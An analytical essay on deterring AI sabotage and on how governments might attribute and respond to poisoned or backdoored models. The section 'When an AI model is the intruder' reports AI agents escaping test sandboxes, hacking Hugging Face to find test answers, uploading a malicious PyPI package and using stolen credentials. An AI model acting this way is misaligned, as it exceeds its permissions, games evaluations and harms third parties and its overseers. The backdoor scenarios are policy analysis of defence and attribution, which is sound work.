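Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that a government could follow its rival's progress closely enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. American officials said they were surprised when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, built with much less computing power than American companies used for comparable models. If the United States had relied on chip counts to decide when to sabotage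 China, it could have acted too late.

A state that threatens sabotage could also carry it out by mistake. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Inspections would reduce such errors, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular, because states are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

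Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The threat may not explain this restraint, since other countries may have had no good reason to attack the grid. A blackout is also easy to see, while a laboratory could automate its research with no visible change outside.

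### Could sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. Covert sabotage works mainly by denial, and he doubts that it can obstruct a project enough to deter a rival. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model if something goes wrong, and a government that expected superintelligence to bring world dominance would hardly stop pursuing it to avoid a delay.

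He bases this partly on tabletop exercises, in which people play governments in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese teams commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. Both sides kept developing AI, only more slowly. Abecassis had yet to see spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development altogether. He admits that the sample is small, and players in an exercise don't face the real consequences of a mistake.

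In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training elsewhere. Better algorithms would also survive any attack on hardware. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect improved algorithms and chips to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so they think sabotage could slow progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

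Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also argue that threats can be useful even if they don't stop the project. A rival that kept going would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

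This is a good argument for threatening chip supplies or data centres, but a weaker one for poisoning training data. None of the advantages described would make a government that poisoned data very confident about when the poison would take effect or how much damage it would do.

### What a short delay would be worth

A delay matters more when the race is close. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. The gap may have changed since, so the calculations below also use leads of three months and one month.

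If effective compute grows fourfold each year, wasting 5% of it delays a developer by about two weeks. American sabotage on that scale could extend a three-month American lead to three and a half months, while Chinese sabotage could reduce it to two and a half. Either might matter if both countries were about to finish an important model, but neither would change who was ahead.

To draw level, the country behind would have to waste much more. If the leader is ahead by *t* years and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the leader has *g*^*t* times as much as its rival. Sabotage that wastes a fraction *f* of the leader's compute makes the two equal when (1 − *f*) × *g*^*t* = 1, so:

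*f* = 1 − *g*^(−*t*)

The table gives this fraction for Wildeford and Delaney's six-month lead and for the two shorter leads. The last column is for a hypothetical, very fast recursion.

| Leader's advantage | *g* = 4 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 17% | 32% |
| 3 months | 29% | 44% | 68% |
| 6 months | 50% | 68% | 90% |

With a three-month gap and fourfold annual growth, China would have to waste 29% of the leader's effective compute to catch up, which would be hard to hide for long. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year with the same gap, China would have to waste 68%. Secret sabotage would therefore be least likely to close the gap during a recursion, which is when a rival would be most determined to act, according to MAIM. That could push the rival towards open attacks.

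The formula treats sabotage as a loss of compute and assumes that both countries progress at the same rate. A saboteur who subverted the AI systems doing the research might cause more damage, because those systems could pass their flaws on to later models. But the formula also treats the leading country as a single developer. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, so if China crippled the best one, the United States would still have its second-best.

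A country that is behind would gain more from theft than from sabotage. A stolen copy could close most of the gap at once, and states already tolerate a great deal of spying. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. The leader has little to gain from copying a weaker model, so it may find sabotage more tempting, especially if it fears losing its lead.

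### The top of the ladder

MAIM's most serious danger is that a dispute over AI could lead to nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how better security could cause this. Frontier developers may become much harder to hack, perhaps by using many AI systems to find and fix their own weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

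On this argument, strong defences against tampering could make a crisis worse by removing the milder options. Hendrycks proposes protecting AI projects against terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, but not necessarily against superpowers. This would be difficult for training data, because the usual defences work against anyone who tries to alter a dataset, and a developer couldn't safely weaken them for a foreign intelligence service.

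Fear of escalation also makes the threats less believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States declared in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than that response. The same fear would make covert tampering more attractive than an open attack, because delaying a training run by two weeks is unlikely to start a nuclear war.

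Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, makes a related objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which appeared after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, which he warns could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

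Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, because leaders might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an unrestrained race, like MAIM, would raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which would raise it more.

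### Would tampering become routine?

Under MAIM, states could reserve sabotage for emergencies only if they treated covert sabotage as a serious step. MAIM's escalation ladder makes that difficult by placing covert sabotage just above spying, which states already do all the time. An official who wanted to poison a rival's data could call it a mild warning, or self-defence if they feared falling behind.

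*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theoretic study from RAND, also points towards routine sabotage. It models the race between the United States and China. When the two play a single round, the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. The tabletop exercises produced a similar pattern of mutual sabotage, but neither result shows what real governments would do.

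Routine tampering would be more dangerous under MAIM than without it. A government that found poisoned data would know that its rival had a published theory in which covert sabotage comes before open cyberattacks and missile strikes, so it might mistake a small operation for the start of a larger one. The risk would be greatest when one country seemed close to a recursion, because each would then expect the other to escalate.

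Some researchers at RAND would rather make sabotage less useful than threaten it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each disperses and protects its own systems. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to restrict the pace of progress.

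A promise not to tamper would be as hard to verify as any other limit on hidden operations. Resilience doesn't depend on trusting rivals or identifying the saboteur, because a developer that can detect corrupted data and quickly retrain a model loses less to any sabotage. But if a rival believed the developer was about to gain permanent dominance, better protection could also convince the rival that it had to attack soon or lose the chance.

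## What would a government do if it found its models had been poisoned?

A government that discovered a poisoned model would probably repair the model first, and might not accuse anyone for months. Investigators would have to rule out engineering mistakes, criminals and misbehaving AI systems before they could blame a foreign state. Surveys also suggest that people want a milder response to a cyberattack than to a physical attack that does the same harm. Deaths, or a military failure during a crisis, could push officials to act before they were sure of the cause.

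### From a strange answer to an accusation

Suppose an engineer at an American bank notices that a coding model keeps writing faulty login checks, but only in files that mention the bank's payment system. The engineer tells the company that built the model. Its staff would first look for ordinary causes, because models write insecure code for many reasons. They might swap in other banks' names and run the same requests through older versions of the model. If only this bank's files caused the fault, and only in the newest version, they would start to suspect a backdoor.

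The staff would then search the training data for the source of the poisoning. If they found poisoned examples in a private fine-tuning dataset, they would suspect an employee, a supplier or an intruder, and might be able to tell which from login records. Poisoned web pages would lead them to sites the company doesn't own. They might also find nothing, because some kinds of poison contain neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag altered code, but poisoned data leaves no obvious traces in the finished model.

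A government could learn of the poisoning long after the damage began. In the attack that Banerjee and Aarne imagine for 2028, the company discovers the backdoor nine months after it releases the model. By then the model has written most of the new code at American companies, and nobody can tell which code is safe. Businesses and agencies have to rewrite years of software, and Chinese companies gain customers abroad. Officials would have to start repairs long before they established who was responsible.

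The company would also have to decide whether to tell the government. Intelligence agencies could check the suspicious accounts against what they know about foreign hackers. But reporting the poisoning would expose the company's data and methods, and what it reported could leak and frighten customers. If the company told officials privately, they could take their time responding and perhaps protest in secret. If it published its findings, or an outside researcher did, the public would expect a response almost immediately.

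### What text on a website can prove

If the search turned up 300 documents on public websites, all recommending the same faulty login check for the bank's payment system, they would help explain what the model learned but wouldn't show who wrote them. The accounts might be anonymous or stolen, and the websites might have deleted their login records. A foreign intelligence service could post through computers in a third country and have a language model write the text, so that the style wouldn't identify the service.

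Even if investigators identified who wrote the poisoned text, the author might not have meant to poison a model. Programmers post bad advice in good faith, and other programmers copy it. Researchers publish poisoned examples to warn people about them, and propagandists may be writing only for human readers. The case for a deliberate attack would be stronger if apparently unconnected accounts had posted the same rare phrase within a few days, or if an intruder had copied the company's data filters shortly before the text appeared. Investigators would still have to connect those accounts to a government.

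INSS, the Israeli security institute, considers forensic methods for attributing data poisoning immature and costly. Governments have other ways to identify a culprit, such as intercepted messages and informants. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge in *AI Security Priorities* that the United States generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations to their source, but finds it harder to offer proof the public will believe. Publishing an intercepted message might convince other countries, but it would also reveal to the culprit which conversations were being monitored.

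False alarms would make officials more cautious, and a company's own tests would rarely justify an accusation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company investigates 200 cases of strange behaviour in a year and one of them is a foreign backdoor. If its tests flag 90% of real backdoors and 2% of innocent faults, they will produce an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about four false ones, so a flagged case has only an 18% chance of being a foreign attack. If an intelligence agency then found evidence that was 20 times as likely to exist if a foreign state was responsible as if it wasn't, the chance would rise to 82%.

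### When an AI model is the intruder

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that developers around the world download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's internal systems through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and reached some internal datasets. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets. It reported the break-in to law enforcement but named no suspect, so investigators had to work out who was behind it.

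An investigator who knew only this could reasonably have suspected a state, because the intruder was skilled and had entered a company whose files many other developers use for training. Such a company would be an excellent place to plant poison.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The article also reports that the two companies gave different accounts of how the models got in. Rival governments could argue for years about a similar breach, since even two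 companies that were cooperating openly differed about this one.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, the American models it tried first refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model from a Chinese developer. A government that suspected China of poisoning its models would hesitate to do the same, since a Chinese model could itself have a backdoor.

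Anthropic found similar incidents when it checked its own tests. Its Claude models had broken into outside systems while trying to solve hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly. Two of the first three companies affected hadn't noticed, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. They learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, but a foreign intelligence service would not have told them. Anthropic itself took until August to find a fourth break-in, from January.

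In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 opened an account with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. To an outside observer, this would look much like the SolarWinds operation.

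The case also shows how hard it is to establish intent. Anthropic had a full record of what Claude did and wrote, and could rerun the model from any point. In July, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because the model believed they were simulated. After more tests, it concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away strong evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. Anthropic regretted relying so much on the model's own account of its beliefs. A government investigating a foreign model would have far less evidence.

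Even if investigators trace the damage to a government, that government may not have intended it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. If a test like that damaged a foreign company, investigators could correctly trace the damage to the British government and still be wrong to call it a British attack.

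None of these models poisoned anyone's training data, as far as the companies know. But an agent that can upload a malicious package could also upload a malicious dataset. The risk of a misunderstanding would be greatest between the United States and China. China's minister of state security has already named Claude Mythos as a danger to Chinese infrastructure. If an American model broke into a Chinese laboratory during a badly designed test, Chinese officials might not believe it was an accident.

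### How people respond to cyberattacks

The American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described in Good Authority how they tested whether people judge an attack by its method or by the harm it does. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, each read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure, with varying severity. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55% after an airstrike and 62% after a nuclear attack.

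The method therefore mattered even when the harm was the same. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people can't easily picture a cyberattack on that scale, and that they expect the culprit to be harder to identify. Both reasons would apply even more to a poisoned model. But 42% is a large minority, so a president who wanted to retaliate could find plenty of support. The respondents volunteered for paid online work, so they may not represent Americans in general. People may also react differently to real deaths.

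Economic damage can also provoke strong reactions. Leal and Musgrave found that people chose about the same retaliation for billions of dollars in damage as for several deaths, according to the online security magazine Inkstick. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less than the amount of harm. An operation against a government agency might therefore anger the American public even if officials regarded the operation as fairly normal.

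Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* argues that secrecy affects whether an attack leads to escalation more than the attack's method or harm does, because it changes how certain people are about the culprit and when they find out. If so, a backdoor that took a year to discover and another year to trace would probably produce less support for retaliation than an attack with an obvious culprit. The paper also reviews earlier studies in which people supported retaliation for cyberattacks that caused casualties but preferred restraint in response to election interference. Poisoning that only slanted a model's political answers would be closer to election interference.

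In the largest of these surveys, 2,993 people in the United States, Russia and Israel advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals in a crisis. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, who analysed the answers in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), varied whether a cyber incident had started the crisis and whether the possible responses included cyber operations.

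| Respondents | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Few people in any country wanted to escalate, whether or not the crisis had begun with a cyber incident. Cyber options also seemed to replace some military ones. Among Americans, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they had them. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations give governments a way to respond without going to war.

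The survey doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers didn't compare a cyberattack with a physical attack that did equal harm, and people may be calmer about "Green" and "Purple" than about their own country. The two researchers also ran 277 war-game experiments with security professionals, business people and students, and wrote in The Washington Post that players were reluctant to escalate with cyber options. But the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that no two nuclear powers have yet used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and finds no basis in academic research for confidence that such operations would calm one.

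War games also show that a government's response depends heavily on identifying the culprit. In a set of games whose report The Republic of Agora (2025) republished, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that tested a harder case. Fifty participants, including 17 current or former American officials, played the president's security advisers after a cyberattack of unknown origin killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

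The participants' preferred response depended on who had poisoned the models, and the responses were incompatible. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move against China quickly, before it could act around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help in shutting down networks. Wrongly blaming China could have made an enemy of a country whose help they needed.

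The RAND participants identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might control. After a poisoning, a government could similarly withdraw the model, preserve the training records and check other models that had used the same data. All of these steps count as tolerance, so a government could look tolerant only because it hadn't yet identified the attacker. But the participants leaned towards more aggressive action when they feared that more attacks were coming, and a government that found one backdoor would have good reason to fear others.

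### What governments have prepared

American agencies have prepared more to prevent poisoning than to respond to it. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and FBI joined British, Australian and New Zealand agencies in publishing guidance called *AI Data Security*. They treat maliciously modified data as one of three main risks, and advise organisations to record where their data comes from and use digital signatures to detect changes. The guidance is technical and doesn't cover how a government should respond to a foreign attack.

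The United States also tests Chinese models. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That is a reason to avoid the model for sensitive work, but it doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor, since a model without one can still be easy to mislead and a model with one can do well on such a test.

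In August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security publicly warned about poisoned data. It described risks to finance, public safety and medicine, and called for closer supervision of data sources. Like the American guidance, the warning was mainly about prevention.

Neither government has published a list of responses to tampering. In a July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues find that the United States has not clearly committed to any response if a foreign state stole or sabotaged its companies' AI. In October 2024 the US government declared protecting American AI from foreign spies a top intelligence priority, but it didn't say what would happen to a country that attacked that AI. No office is responsible for developing such a policy. Rivals could reasonably conclude that the risk of carrying out an attack is acceptable.

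The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important of their proposals. The group was small, with 14 people at the main workshop, and some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security. Gekker and colleagues want a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a short public statement that leaves the exact response open. Leaving the response open would be useful when the attack is tampering, because a government that had promised to punish every attack would be under pressure to blame someone on weak evidence.

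Officials also need to hear about incidents. The experts ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre under the Department of Homeland Security where AI companies and security agencies could warn each other. A company that found a suspicious trigger could ask whether others had seen it, which might reveal a campaign that looked like a bug to each company alone.

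*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only if these happened outside structured testing. A company that found a dormant backdoor during its own tests might therefore not have to report it. The Hugging Face break-in might also have been exempt, because it happened during a test.

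In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the United States and China did not sign. So the two governments most likely to suspect each other of poisoning couldn't rely on the agreement to explain an accident.

### What would push a response beyond tolerance

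Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, lists features that make an attack more serious, including physical damage, violence, harm to civilians and large economic effects. She also argues that limits are stronger when they concern an act's direct effects rather than effects that spread through a chain of events. A poisoned model causes harm through such a chain, so officials could disagree about how serious the attack was.

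Deaths would put the most pressure on a government to respond. If a backdoor shut down hospital equipment and patients died, few leaders could answer with only a private warning. But they would have to show that the planted behaviour caused the deaths and that the attacker could have expected people to die. A dozen deaths spread over a year, each with another possible cause, might provoke less anger than one visible disaster.

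A military failure would be most dangerous during a crisis. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise about a conflict over Taiwan, with an AI agent playing the attacker. When the American side defended its other systems, the agent turned to the logistics software, where its targets included the training data. A government that found such tampering while Chinese ships were moving towards Taiwan could take it as the opening move of a war, even if it was years old. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calmer times but make mistakes more likely in an acute crisis.

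If the poisoning had spread through civilian software, the government would find it difficult to respond quietly. It can repair one army's model in secret, but it would have to tell thousands of companies why they need to replace their code. The public would learn about the attack, and the cost could easily reach billions of dollars, a loss that survey respondents treated as seriously as several deaths. Other countries would have to replace their code too, and could join sanctions.

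Damage to a model's safety training could alarm governments even if nobody had yet exploited the damage. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain part of the improvement in how its models reason. An attacker who corrupted that training could produce a capable model that was much more likely to break into other people's systems, perhaps including the attacker's own.

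The victim might then need the attacker's help, because the attacker might be the only one who knows the trigger, which documents were poisoned and which other models were trained on them. The victim could privately offer not to retaliate in return for this information, but the attacker would first have to admit what it had done.
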